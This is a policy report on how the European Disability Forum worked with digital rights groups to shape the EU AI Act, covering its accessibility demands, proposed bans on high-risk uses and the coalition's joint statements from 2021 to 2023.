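# The European Disability Forum in the civil society coalition on the EU AI Act

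## What is the European Disability Forum, and why did it join other rights groups on the AI Act?

The European Disability Forum (EDF) is an umbrella body of organisations run by disabled people and their families across Europe. Its member organisations founded it in 1996 so that disabled people would take part in European decisions about them. From 2021 it worked with European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, Amnesty International and other rights groups to change the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. EDF helped draft this coalition's main joint statements, though the coalition's membership varied from statement to statement.

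The European Disability Forum (EDF) says it defends the interests of more than 100 million people. The European Commission's *Enhancing the strategy for the rights of persons with disabilities* (2026) gives a lower figure, around 90 million, but that covers only the EU, and EDF also has members outside it. According to EDF's *General Assembly 2026* (2026), 94 organisations from 42 countries took part in that year's meeting. EDF's full members are national disability councils and European organisations for particular groups, such as the European Union of the Deaf and Autism-Europe.

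These members set the general direction. The assembly approves a yearly work plan, adopts motions and elects a president and a Board every four years. EDF's *Our Board* describes the Board that served until 2026 as a president and 30 members, 16 of them from national councils and 14 from European organisations. The Board supervises the staff, who do the daily lobbying. The staff wrote a position paper on AI in November 2021 with help from the Board and an email group of members who know about technology. On 1 April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted, the Board adopted its own list of eleven demands, the *Resolution on the EU Artificial intelligence Act* (2023).

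### "Nothing about us without us"

That phrase is the disability movement's motto, and a treaty makes it a legal obligation. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD) binds every EU member state and also the EU itself, which ratified it in 2011, as the European Economic and Social Committee notes. Article 4(3) requires governments to closely consult disabled people and actively involve them, through the organisations that represent them, when making laws and policies that concern them. EDF is one of these organisations, so it can argue that the EU is obliged to hear it on AI. The duty covers consultation only, so lawmakers can still decide against EDF after hearing its views.

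In a submission to the UN expert on disability rights, EDF said that it had answered the Commission's consultations before the AI proposal came out, and that the Commission had "largely ignored" its feedback (European Disability Forum, 2021). As evidence, it cited how little attention the proposal paid to accessibility. This shows that EDF had not persuaded the Commission at this stage, but not whether anyone there seriously considered its feedback.

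EDF's demands also draw on the substance of the CRPD. Article 9 requires equal access to information and communications technology, and Article 5 forbids discrimination. The EU had already put part of Article 9 into law through the European Accessibility Act of 2019, which sets accessibility requirements for a list of products and services, including payment terminals, e-readers, online shops, consumer banking, and the websites and apps of many transport services. Member states had until June 2022 to write these requirements into national law, and most of the rules have applied since June 2025. They also apply to online shops that run on AI. Recruitment software is not on the list, which is one reason EDF wanted the AI Act to impose accessibility requirements too, with an explicit reference to the 2019 law.

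### Two cases of harm

EDF does not oppose AI. In 2023 the European AI & Society Fund, a foundation that funds EDF's work on AI, interviewed EDF's AI policy officer, Kave Noori, and its human rights policy coordinator, Marine Uldry (*Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*). They began with the benefits of AI, such as speech-to-text software that lets a journalist with limited mobility write articles, and then told a story about a car.

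Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian professor of inclusive design, tested how machine-learning models for self-driving cars would respond to a friend of hers who crosses intersections by moving her wheelchair backwards. In the simulation, the models failed to recognise the friend as a pedestrian and ran her over. After training on more traffic situations, the common remedy for an inaccurate model, they ran her over again with greater certainty.

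Treviranus (2017) had already described a likely mechanism in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, explaining that developers clean their data to find the dominant patterns and throw out unusual cases as noise. Disabled people are often the unusual cases, so more footage of ordinary crossings mostly strengthens the ordinary pattern. The 2017 article also mentions a friend called Adam who travels backwards in a wheelchair, but Treviranus uses his example to warn about what automated cars might do and doesn't report a simulation. Her later account of the test, on the podcast page for *The human starburst* by This is HCD, matches EDF's. The interview includes no model names or figures, so the story is better evidence of how such a failure can happen than of how often cars now on the road would fail.

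In its position paper, *Disability perspective on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), EDF asked for training data that represent the full variety of disabled people and come from disabled people themselves, rather than from, say, a sighted person in a blindfold. This is a better request than "more data". But someone who moves in a very rare way will be rare even in a representative sample, so developers would also have to test deliberately whether their systems work for such people.

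The second case, from the annex to that paper, is an algorithm built for Austria's public employment service, the AMS. It gave lower scores to women, disabled people and people over 30. It also marked women down for having children, but not men. EDF pointed out how these deductions add up for a disabled mother over 30. A system that learns from a labour market in which employers pass over disabled people can reproduce that pattern quite accurately, without anyone having made a technical mistake.

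EDF argued that existing EU anti-discrimination law protected disabled people in employment and training but not in other areas of life. Even in employment, job applicants can hardly bring a case if they do not know that an algorithm scored them. EDF concluded that the AI Act would itself have to include protections for disabled people.

### What the Commission proposed, and how a proposal becomes law

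The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It followed the model of product-safety law, in which a manufacturer has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. An explainer by the European Disability Forum from October 2023 sets out four levels of risk:

- The Commission proposed to ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people's general conduct.
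- High-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job interview, a university place, a benefit or a loan, would face strict rules.
- For a middle group, including chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI.
- Everything else, spam filters for instance, would get no new obligations.

The proposal placed most of the duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. Providers would check their own compliance for high-risk systems, except those that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies. The proposal required much less of the deployer (which it calls the "user"), such as the employer or benefits office that uses the system. EDF objected that the same product can have very different effects depending on who uses it. Smart-home technology can help a disabled person live independently, but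 an abusive partner can use it to do harm.

Accessibility was mainly optional. Providers of systems below the high-risk level could choose whether to draw up a code of conduct and whether to commit to accessibility in it. EDF wrote that this "reinforces the paternalistic approach to disability", because it treats a right under the CRPD as a favour from companies. EDF wanted binding accessibility requirements at every level of risk, reasoning that a supposedly harmless system can still hurt someone who cannot read the instructions for stopping it.

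The product-safety model was awkward for rights groups in general. Product law has an obvious place for manufacturers, inspectors and customers, but a jobseeker whom the AMS algorithm scores is none of these. When the European AI & Society Fund, then called the European AI Fund, summarised reports from its first grantees, it listed the product-safety framing among the things some of them had struggled with.

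The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, each settle on their own version of a Commission proposal. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in closed-door talks called a trilogue, and both institutions have to approve the result. On the AI Act, the responsible Parliament committees released a draft report on 20 April 2022, and the Council agreed its position that December. The committees voted in May 2023 and the full Parliament in June, after which the trilogue began. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, both institutions approved it in the first half of 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In June 2026, Parliament and the Council amended it with another regulation, the AI Omnibus, which delays the high-risk rules.

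EDF told the UN expert in 2021 that Parliament was generally open to civil society, while the Council was hard to influence because its procedures were opaque. Other groups had the same experience, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023).

### How the coalition divided the work

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, was already looking for allies outside its field before the AI Act proposal came out. In *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*, EDRi describes workshops with groups that represent the people most affected by AI, and a mobilisation of more than 60 human rights organisations. Computer Weekly names EDRi as the coordinator of the first big joint statement, in November 2021. The European AI & Society Fund credits EDRi and Access Now, an international digital rights group, with coordinating the coalition.

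EDF was one of ten organisations that drafted the 2021 statement. Fourteen organisations drafted the next major statement, in April 2023. Eight groups, including EDF, helped draft both; Amnesty International helped draft only the second.

Between the two statements the coalition produced a set of issue papers with proposed amendments, most of which came out in May 2022. A group with specialist knowledge usually took the lead on each. Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal* lists who led what, and European Digital Rights' *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* largely matches it. The papers that matter most here are these:

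| Subject | Who led the drafting |
|---|---|
| Accessibility requirements for all AI systems | EDF |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Access Now, EDRi and EDF |
| Public transparency, including the EU database of high-risk systems | AlgorithmWatch |
| Information for people affected by AI | Panoptykon Foundation |
| Ban on predictive policing | Fair Trials and EDRi |
| Deployers' duties and fundamental rights impact assessments | EDRi |
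| Complaints and redress | EDRi |

AlgorithmWatch studies automated decision-making, Panoptykon is a Polish group that campaigns against surveillance, and Fair Trials works on criminal justice. A fundamental rights impact assessment is a written study of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights, made before a deployer first uses the system.

The joint statements summarized the demands in these papers. European Digital Rights' *European Parliament* (2023), the April 2023 statement, covers most demands in a line or two, with links to the relevant papers. The line on accessibility links to EDF's website, and the one on registering high-risk systems links to AlgorithmWatch's. A parliamentary assistant could click through from a brief demand to draft legal wording. By signing the same statement, more than 70 other groups also backed EDF's demand on accessibility, and EDF backed demands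 on policing and border control that others had written.

EDF had planned from the start to work with other groups. It explained in a footnote to its 2021 position paper that the proposal contained too much for it to cover alone. It would write its own amendments on matters of particular importance to disabled people, and support partners on wider questions such as governance and accountability. In the same paper, EDF backed EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC on the right to complain, and added that complaint procedures must be accessible. It also backed EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law on impact assessments, and asked in the paper's summary that these assessments also cover accessibility.

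Digital rights groups also learned from EDF. Technology companies had been claiming that emotion recognition, software that guesses feelings from faces or voices, helps autistic people. Access Now and EDRi asked EDF and the European Council of Autistic People whether this was true. According to the European AI & Society Fund, both organisations doubted that the technology was needed or would work. In its paper on emotion recognition, the coalition calls for a ban, with a narrow exception for assistive technology. Digital rights groups could have opposed emotion recognition without this advice, but they would have found it much harder to answer a claim about what autistic people need.

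Some civil society groups lobbied on different grounds. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner (2026) contrasts digital rights organisations with newer, US-based AI groups that mainly wanted the Act to reduce existential and systemic risks. Fenner expects one view of risk to prevail over the other because civil society has so little room for influence in the EU.

### Reasons, money and limits

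Noori and Uldry told the European AI & Society Fund that EDF took up AI because the Commission's proposal made it more aware that the disability movement had to be part of the discussion. EDF was also hearing from other marginalised groups about algorithms that discriminated in social security and hiring. Noori and Uldry valued being able to get advice from the other groups in the coalition and to support each other's positions. They called the effort to interest the rest of the disability movement in AI "an uphill battle".

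EDF helped to draft the first statement about a year before it received its AI grant, so the money does not explain why it joined. The fund chose EDF as one of 14 new grantees in late 2022. Noori started as AI policy officer in January 2023, in time for the votes in Parliament, and the project he works on runs until the end of 2027. The two interviewees called the support a "gamechanger" for EDF's capacity. They were speaking to the funder, but EDF did gain a dedicated member of staff for AI, which its accessibility officer had been handling in 2021. The fund also paid for work by EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Panoptykon, so much of the coalition relied on one source of money.

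Noori and Uldry said that some issues mattered a great deal to particular national members of EDF, who would have gained from lobbying on them directly alongside EDF's joint work, but many could not afford to. They were interested, but in many countries they were busy making sure that their own members had shelter and social support. EDF passed on part of its grant to seven member organisations. Its Latvian member held a conference on AI, for example, and the European Council of Autistic People ran a training course. The *EDF AI Grants Call document* (2023) set grants at 500 to 3,000 euros each, with results due by the end of October 2023, about six weeks before the trilogue deal. Such grants could pay for an event, but not for someone to follow a law through a national ministry. The lack of money probably mattered most in the Council, where national governments decide and where national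 disability councils would have been better placed to lobby than an office in Brussels.

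## What did the November 2021 joint statement ask for, and what was EDF's part in it?

On 30 November 2021, seven months after the Commission published its proposal, the coalition released *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement with nine goals for Parliament and the Council. EDF drafted it with nine other organisations: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon, Fair Trials, the digital rights groups Bits of Freedom and epicenter.works, PICUM (which works for undocumented migrants), and ANEC (which represents consumers when technical standards are set). Amnesty International signed the statement but did not help draft it.

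Sources give different numbers of signatories, apparently because organisations kept joining. The statement's opening gives 114, but AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115. One version of the statement still gives 114 in its opening but lists 120 names, including Human Rights Watch, which is not on AlgorithmWatch's list. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) also gives 120 (EDRi and 119 others). By May 2022 the coalition counted 123, according to Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022).

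Judging by their names, only three of the 120 signatories are disability organisations: EDF and national bodies from Belgium and Denmark. EDF's influence in the coalition came from helping to draft the statement, not from the number of disability groups that signed.

### The nine goals

Seven of the nine goals mention disability. The exceptions are goal 1, which would let the EU update every risk category as technology changes, and goal 7, which covers AI's use of energy and other resources.

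Goal 2 was to widen the bans in the Commission's proposal. The Commission had proposed to ban AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age or disability, but only if it causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The signatories wanted to drop the harm condition, because they saw the manipulation itself as a harm, and to cover other vulnerabilities, such as those linked to ethnic origin, poverty or migration status. The Commission's text already covered disability, so disabled people stood to gain mainly from the removal of the harm condition. The signatories also called for full bans on emotion recognition, remote biometric identification in public places and AI that predicts crime.

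Under Goal 3, the signatories wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before each new deployment. They argued that a provider, checking the system before selling it, cannot foresee everything customers will do with it. The deployer would have to identify the groups that the system was likely to affect, then assess its impact on their rights, the environment and the public interest, as well as its accessibility for disabled people. It makes sense to ask deployers about accessibility because they choose the setting. For example, a benefits office could buy software that works well with a screen reader, which reads text aloud, and then install it on a touchscreen that blind visitors cannot use.

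Goal 4 is about public transparency. Under the draft Act, only providers had to enter high-risk systems in the EU database, so a jobseeker could have found out that a company sells recruitment software, but not which employers use it. The signatories wanted deployers to register each use before it began, giving their own name and the provider's, the purpose and context, the groups concerned and the results of the FRIA. They also wanted providers to publish more about how their systems work, and the database to be free for anyone to consult and accessible to disabled people.

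The signatories also called it "incoherent" that the proposal required notices to individuals about chatbots and deepfakes but not about high-risk systems in general. They wanted the notice for a high-risk system to include the operator's name, the system's general purpose, information about the right to an explanation and a link to the database entry.

Goal 5 was meant to fill the largest gap for people who suffer harm, since the proposal gave them no rights of their own and no means of redress. The signatories asked for four things:

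- People would have a right not to be subject to AI systems that the Act bans or that break its rules.
- They would have a right to a clear explanation, in a form accessible to disabled people, of any decision made with the help of an AI system that the Act covers.
- Individuals and groups whose rights under the Act had been infringed would have a right to an effective remedy.
- Public interest organisations could complain to the national authority, which would then have to investigate.

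These rights would be of little use without the notices in goal 4. The organisations' right to complain could be especially useful in discrimination cases, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, while a disability organisation may hear from dozens of people the same system rejected.

Goal 8 deals with technical standards. Under EU product law, companies usually show that they comply by following standards from private bodies, which the signatories described as "largely dominated by industry actors". They did not want these bodies to settle political questions, such as how to address bias. They also asked that AI standards be consistent, at a minimum, with those for the European Accessibility Act.

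Goal 9 includes a demand about guardianship. EU data protection law lets organisations process health data without consent to protect someone's vital interests, if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Many people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities are legally incapable only because they have a guardian. EDF's position paper of the same month overstates the exception, as if the law required no consent at all for such people. The joint statement says more cautiously that the rules may be "insufficient" in some uses of AI, but it asks only that the AI Act protect these people's data, without specifying how.

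Goal 6 calls for accessibility requirements that cover all AI systems, whatever their level of risk, and the manuals and information that come with them. Its wording is almost identical to a sentence in EDF's position paper, and the demand on guardianship also closely matches EDF's wording. EDF is the likely source of both demands, because it was the only disability organisation among the drafters and its executive committee had received a paper on the subject that autumn, *EDF Position on EC Artificial Intelligence proposal* (2021). The match alone does not prove who wrote the sentences first, since both documents came out in November 2021. The line on accessibility standards could just as well have come from ANEC.

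When Sarah Chander of EDRi told Computer Weekly what the Act needed "as a minimum", she listed bans, impact assessments and redress, but not accessibility. This is only one comment to a journalist, but it suggests that accessibility, though included in the joint statement, may not have been a priority for everyone who signed it. That may be why EDF also needed to make its case separately.

### How EDF consulted its Belgian member

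The Belgian Disability Forum (BDF), which represents Belgium in EDF, recorded how EDF consulted its members. Shortly before publication, EDF's director, Catherine Naughton, asked members whether they agreed to EDF co-signing the statement, whether they wanted to sign it themselves, and whether they had questions or comments. In an internal note, the BDF complained that the request came too late to change the text, which it could only endorse. It said there had been too little time to read the statement along with the proposal and its annexes, 140 pages in all.

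The BDF's secretariat commented anyway, in the margins of a draft of *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. Goal 2 of the draft listed several vulnerable groups but not disabled people. The BDF objected that a partial list made some groups look more "legitimate" than others, and the final text names disability. The BDF also wanted "at the minimum" added after the references to the European Accessibility Act in goals 6 and 8, because it regarded that law as a minimum standard. The final text has "at a minimum" in goal 8 but not in goal 6.

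The final statement reflects two of these three suggestions, although the BDF had expected none of them to be included. Others may have asked for the same changes. At the BDF's board meeting on 7 December, the president reported that EDF had duly taken the comments into account, but the minutes contain no link between the comments and particular edits (Belgian Disability Forum, *Conseil d'administration*, 2021). The documents show that EDF consulted a national member before publication, though late in the process, but not that members helped to choose the demands.

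On 2 December, the Belgian Disability Forum sent the statement to Belgium's minister for European affairs and asked her to take it into account in the Council (*Appel de la société civile pour un règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2021). It also wrote to the prime minister and the regional governments. Its secretariat had noted on the draft that the organisation lacked the resources to take part in national standard-setting, which goal 8 encourages.

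### Why EDF wanted rules for low-risk AI

EDF developed the argument for goal 6 in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an April 2022 paper that eight other organisations supported. EDF criticised Recital 81 and Article 69(2), which left accessibility to voluntary codes, and pointed out that the proposal gave deployers no accessibility duties. It wanted binding requirements for both providers and deployers.

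With the reference to the European Accessibility Act that EDF asked for, lawmakers would not have needed to write separate technical rules on accessibility for the AI Act. Annex I of the 2019 law sets out what makes a digital product or service accessible. Under Article 24, anything that meets those requirements also meets the accessibility obligations in other EU laws, unless those laws provide otherwise. A company that already complied with the 2019 law would therefore not have faced a second set of rules. EDF pointed out that the EU had used such references before, for instance in its regulation on rail passengers' rights. But Article 24 only helps a company to meet an obligation that another law imposes, so it would not make recruitment software accessible if the AI Act imposed no such obligation.

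EDF wanted the requirements to cover low-risk systems because whether a system is dangerous can depend on who is using it. A smart home appliance that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone who cannot operate its controls. EDF also gave the example of a self-driving car with an inaccessible interface, but this is less persuasive because few people would call a self-driving car low-risk.

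Other inaccessible systems exclude people without endangering them. EDF mentioned speech recognition, smart assistants and websites where businesses hire remote workers for small tasks. Disabled employees also work with AI. If an AI system's controls do not work with a screen reader, a blind specialist cannot supervise it.

Existing accessibility law and voluntary codes were largely enough for some products, such as online shops. In its position paper, EDF acknowledged that other EU laws already required accessibility in public procurement and on public bodies' websites. The law left a wider gap for the software that private employers use and for many devices in the home. Voluntary codes were unlikely to close that gap because providers were free to ignore them.

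In a comment on the draft, the BDF's secretariat also recalled that during negotiations on the 2019 European Accessibility Act, the European authorities had turned down requests to go further by promising that specific legislation would cover the matter. If this is right, it would be unfair to cite the 2019 law as a reason to leave accessibility out of the AI Act.

A better objection is that EDF did not estimate what its proposal would cost the maker of, say, a spam filter. The cost would probably be smaller than "all AI systems" suggests, because accessibility rules mostly concern controls, displays and instructions, and many low-risk systems have few of these. Still, small developers would have to find out which rules applied to them, and EDF could have said more about how to make that easy.

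### The letter to the Czech presidency

In October 2022, when Czechia held the Council presidency and ministers were working towards a common position, members of the coalition wrote to the Czech deputy prime minister, Ivan Bartoš, and the EU's other digital ministers. EDF's *Artificial Intelligence Act needs to protect human rights* refers to twelve signatories but names eleven. Eleven is probably correct, since AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* lists the same eleven. The copy in Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022) omits Amnesty Tech and lists only ten.

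The signatories repeated the demand for accessibility requirements for providers and deployers of all AI systems. They went further on transparency than in 2021, asking that public authorities register every AI system they used, even low-risk ones. They credited the Council with letting individuals complain about breaches of the Act, but still wanted organisations to be able to complain too. They also wanted people to be able to take both the national authority and the deployer to court. Instead of the explanation requested in the 2021 statement, they asked for clear information on request about decisions made with the help of AI. The information would have to be accessible to disabled people and understandable to children and non-native speakers.

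Much of the letter opposed changes the Council was considering. The most important for disabled jobseekers was a proposal to treat a system as high-risk only if its output was "not purely accessory" to a decision. A provider of software that ranks applicants might argue that the ranking is accessory because a recruiter makes the final choice. The software could then be exempt from the high-risk rules, even if recruiters rarely looked beyond the top of the list. The signatories asked the Council to return to the Commission's wording.

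### Where EDF wanted more than the coalition

Accessibility requirements do not prevent biased decisions. An applicant may complete every field of an accessible form and still get a low score because illness left a gap in their CV. The coalition mainly wanted to address such bias by imposing more duties on deployers and giving more rights to the people affected, whereas EDF wanted to ban many of the systems that make such decisions. EDF could still sign the joint statement, which a note at the end describes as a "baseline agreement" that does not limit signatories with more extensive positions.

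EDF set out its bans in the 2021 position paper. The European Disability Forum (2023) repeated most of them in its Board's resolution of April 2023:

| Use of AI | Joint statement, 2021 | EDF's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding access to education and jobs | Keep as high-risk, with more duties and rights | Ban |
| Deciding access to essential services and benefits | Keep as high-risk, with more duties and rights | Ban, except for prioritising emergency responses |
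| Law enforcement | Ban crime prediction | Ban most uses, except detecting deepfakes and evaluating evidence |
| Migration and asylum | Ban profiling that restricts asylum or makes procedures unfair | Ban most uses, except checking travel documents and helping officials examine applications |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban, but treat research and assistive uses separately |

To support the ban on hiring systems, EDF gave examples in an annex to its position paper. EDF said that HireVue, which assessed video interviews, discriminated against people with unusual facial expressions or voices, including deaf people, blind people and stroke survivors. For public services, EDF cited Estonia, where authorities had used algorithms to reassess people's capacity to work. Some disabled people reportedly lost benefits because the health data were incomplete and there were too few in-person interviews.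 These examples show that such systems can do serious harm, but not that all of them do, and the annex has no figures on how often such errors happen.

The more general argument for a ban is that discrimination is hard to prove. EDF cited researchers at the AI Now Institute, who had pointed out that proving it requires examining a system's results for many candidates. Applicants cannot see those results, and employers, who can, have no incentive to help. The coalition hoped to make some of this information public through FRIAs and the database. The need for a ban depends partly on whether such disclosure would reveal discrimination, and a deployer's own written assessment might well miss it.

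One argument against banning every system that decides access to jobs is that the ban would also rule out any that turned out to be fairer than the recruiters they replaced. Human recruiters pass over disabled applicants too, and EDF did not compare them with the software.

EDF warned that AI could worsen discrimination against disabled asylum seekers, but it did not explain why it would have made an exception to let officials use AI to help examine asylum applications.

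In the 2021 statement, the coalition called for a ban on emotion recognition with no exception for assistive technology. EDF's position paper would have allowed individuals to use emotion recognition as an assistive tool, and the coalition's later paper on the subject added such an exemption. This is good evidence that EDF influenced its partners, although the October 2022 letter again listed the ban without the exemption.

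The body of EDF's 2021 paper allows both research and assistive uses, but the formal recommendation mentions only research. In 2023 EDF's Board called for assistive tools to meet the same safeguards as research, including informed consent and the ability to object. That could be hard in daily life, since an autistic person using an app to interpret other people's expressions would presumably have to ask for their consent before each conversation.

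## What did EDF and the coalition press for during the 2023 negotiations?

Parliament's civil liberties and internal market committees were due to vote on the AI Act on 11 May 2023. Three days earlier, EDF called on the committees' members to make accessibility binding and to refer to the European Accessibility Act, as Agence Europe reported in *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023). In the same appeal, EDF repeated its Board's call for bans on AI that decides access to jobs, education and benefits.

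### The accessibility clause

EDF got part of what it wanted. EDF's Noori and Uldry told the European AI & Society Fund that "hard work and some miracles" had persuaded Parliament's negotiators to make accessibility mandatory for high-risk systems "about 3 days before the vote". The negotiators were the rapporteurs, who lead on a bill for Parliament, and the shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups.

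Noori and Uldry did not say which vote they meant, but it was almost certainly the committee vote. The committees' report of 22 May, published by the European Parliament (2023), already contains a recital on accessibility, three weeks before the full Parliament voted on 14 June. The binding clause was very probably in the report too, because the amendments on either side of it have the same numbers in the report and in the text Parliament adopted. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Reading version of the current draft of the AI Act* (2023), dates the committees' compromise text to 9 May. If "about 3 days" is right, the negotiators conceded at roughly the time of EDF's public appeal.

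The committees adopted the report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June deal with accessibility in two places:

- Amendment 345 would have required providers to "ensure that the high-risk AI system complies with accessibility requirements".
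- Amendment 88 added a recital, which explains a law but creates no duties. It based accessibility on the CRPD and called on providers to comply with the European Accessibility Act and the 2016 directive on public bodies' websites and apps.

The explicit reference to the 2019 law that EDF had wanted therefore appeared only in the recital, so a provider of recruitment software, which is not on that law's list of products, might have argued that no accessibility requirements applied to it. EDF had also asked for a duty on deployers, but the clause did not include one. The recital contains misspellings ("discrilmination" and "wirh"), which is consistent with a late addition, although there are similar slips elsewhere in the amendments.

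### EDF's reaction to Parliament's position

The full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). EDF responded the same day with a statement titled "European Parliament misses chance to ensure accessibility" (European Disability Forum, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). EDF was disappointed that the political groups had not proposed binding accessibility requirements for all AI systems. For systems below high risk, Parliament still relied on voluntary codes of conduct, whose drafters would consider whether accessibility could be improved.

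EDF also objected that people could demand an explanation only of decisions based on high-risk systems. It feared that people affected by other systems would never learn whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. The high-risk list already included hiring, education, credit and benefits, which limited this gap, but the gap would grow if providers could take their own systems off the list.

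Parliament had given individuals and groups of people, but not public interest organisations, the right to complain to a national authority. EDF argued that AI was too complex to leave complaints to the people affected. Parliament did add the AI Act to an EU directive that lets certain organisations sue on behalf of consumers. This would have been little help to a rejected jobseeker or benefits claimant, who is not a consumer in that situation.

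EDF was also "gravely concerned" that Parliament had not banned AI that profiles individual migrants or assesses their risk. It welcomed new transparency duties for providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, because it considered disabled people more likely to be victims of fraud and disinformation. It also welcomed "a full ban on remote biometric recognition", but according to the European AI & Society Fund, Parliament banned live identification in public places and most, but not all, identification from recordings.

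### The July statement

The trilogue opened on 14 June, straight after the vote, and the second political meeting followed on 18 July. The coalition published its statement on 12 July, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023).

Thirteen organisations drafted the statement, according to Amnesty International's copy, *EU Trilogues*. Eight of them, including EDF, had also drafted the 2021 statement. The other five were Amnesty International, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Electronic Frontier Norway and the Hermes Center. The copy lists 150 names, but ECNL and the German group D64 each appear twice, and two entries for Data Privacy Brasil probably refer to one organisation. The consumer group ANEC, which had helped draft the 2021 text, is not listed. Judging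 by the names, EDF was the only disability organisation on the list, whereas three had signed in 2021.

The statement's first part contains eight demands on accountability. Parliament had already met some of them, at least in part:

| What the coalition asked for | What Parliament had adopted in June |
|---|---|
| All public and private deployers must carry out and publish an FRIA before each deployment of a high-risk system, and meaningfully involve civil society and affected people | An FRIA before first use; a published summary only from public authorities and the largest online platforms; consultation optional for small and medium-sized firms |
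| Deployers must register every use of a high-risk system, and every use of any AI system in the public sphere, in the public EU database beforehand | Registration of high-risk systems only, by public authorities and the largest platforms |
| EU-based providers must meet the same requirements when their systems affect people outside the EU | A ban on exporting prohibited systems |
| Accessibility requirements must cover all AI systems | Accessibility requirements for high-risk systems |
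| People must receive notice when AI-assisted decisions affect them, and have a right to seek information | Notice and a right to an explanation for high-risk systems |
| People can complain to a national authority if an AI system has violated their rights | A right to complain for individuals and groups of people |
| People have a right to representation, and public interest organisations can complain on their own account | Collective actions under consumer law, but no complaints by organisations |
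| People have a right to effective remedies when their rights are infringed | A right to take the national authority to court over its decision or its failure to act |

Parliament also adopted a rule on FRIAs that is not among the July demands. If a deployer could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the risks it had found, it would have to refrain from using the system.

The second part of the statement concerned surveillance. The coalition wanted full bans on remote biometric identification in public places, predictive policing and emotion recognition. It also wanted bans on sorting people by sensitive characteristics and on certain uses of AI in migration control. It asked negotiators to reject the Council's exemption for national security and its exceptions for police and migration authorities. In the third part, on lobbying by large technology companies, the coalition asked for a return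 to the Commission's method of deciding which systems were high-risk, and for clear duties on providers of general-purpose AI.

Accessibility had been a separate goal in 2021. In the July statement it gets one line and a mention in the heading of the first part. This does not show that EDF's partners had lost interest, because the statement is brief on nearly everything and the demand still covered all AI systems. It is more telling that the statement mentions disability only in EDF's name, when most of the 2021 goals had mentioned it. A negotiator who didn't follow the statement's links would not have learned from it why accessibility mattered or which law EDF wanted the Act to refer to.

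### Three autumn texts without EDF's signature

Partners of EDF organised three further appeals that autumn. EDF is not on the signature list of any of them.

EDRi, Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC led the first joint statement, on 7 September, according to EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights in the AI Act* (2023). Amnesty International's copy, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), lists 118 signatories. The signatories opposed changes to Article 6, which sets out when a system counts as high-risk. Under the Commission's proposal, any system intended for a listed use, such as evaluating jobseekers, was high-risk. The Council had kept its exception for "purely accessory" systems, and Parliament wanted to exclude those that posed no "significant risk". In Parliament's version, the provider would notify a national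 authority, which would have three months to respond. The signatories argued that companies would decide whether the law applied to them, that countries would interpret the test differently, and that authorities lacked the resources to check.

The European Disability Forum described this appeal in an explainer without saying that it had signed it. The explainer was also slightly wrong to suggest that companies would otherwise have needed a supervisory authority's approval, since most would have checked their own compliance anyway. The change was that they could decide the high-risk rules did not apply to them.

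The second text, a letter of 28 September, dealt with FRIAs and the rule of law. ECNL, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Civic Forum drafted it, and more than 60 organisations signed, according to Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators*. The signatories wanted FRIAs for all high-risk systems, including those used by police, with the findings made public. They also pointed out that, under the Article 6 changes, if a provider exempted its system, the deployer's duties would disappear too. A benefits office could then skip the FRIA because its supplier had exempted the system.

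In October, Access Now, EDRi and ten other organisations wrote to Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, before a trilogue meeting on the 24th. They urged the negotiators to defend Parliament's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and its bans, including the ban on exporting prohibited systems. Without these, they wrote, two and a half years of work "will have been for nothing". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023) contains the letter's text and signatures.

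EDF's missing signatures on the September texts do not mean that it disagreed with them, since it had helped draft the July statement, which already asked for the original Article 6 and for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). That autumn EDF was still campaigning to extend accessibility to medium- and low-risk systems, which was not the subject of those texts.

### The case for exemptions and narrower assessments

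The best argument for allowing exceptions to a list of high-risk uses is that the list can catch harmless tools. For instance, a program that only converts CVs to a standard format is used in recruitment, but it has little influence on who gets the job. In a note of 25 September, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), the Council's Presidency suggested treating listed systems as high-risk by default, unless "exceptionally" they posed no significant risk of harm.

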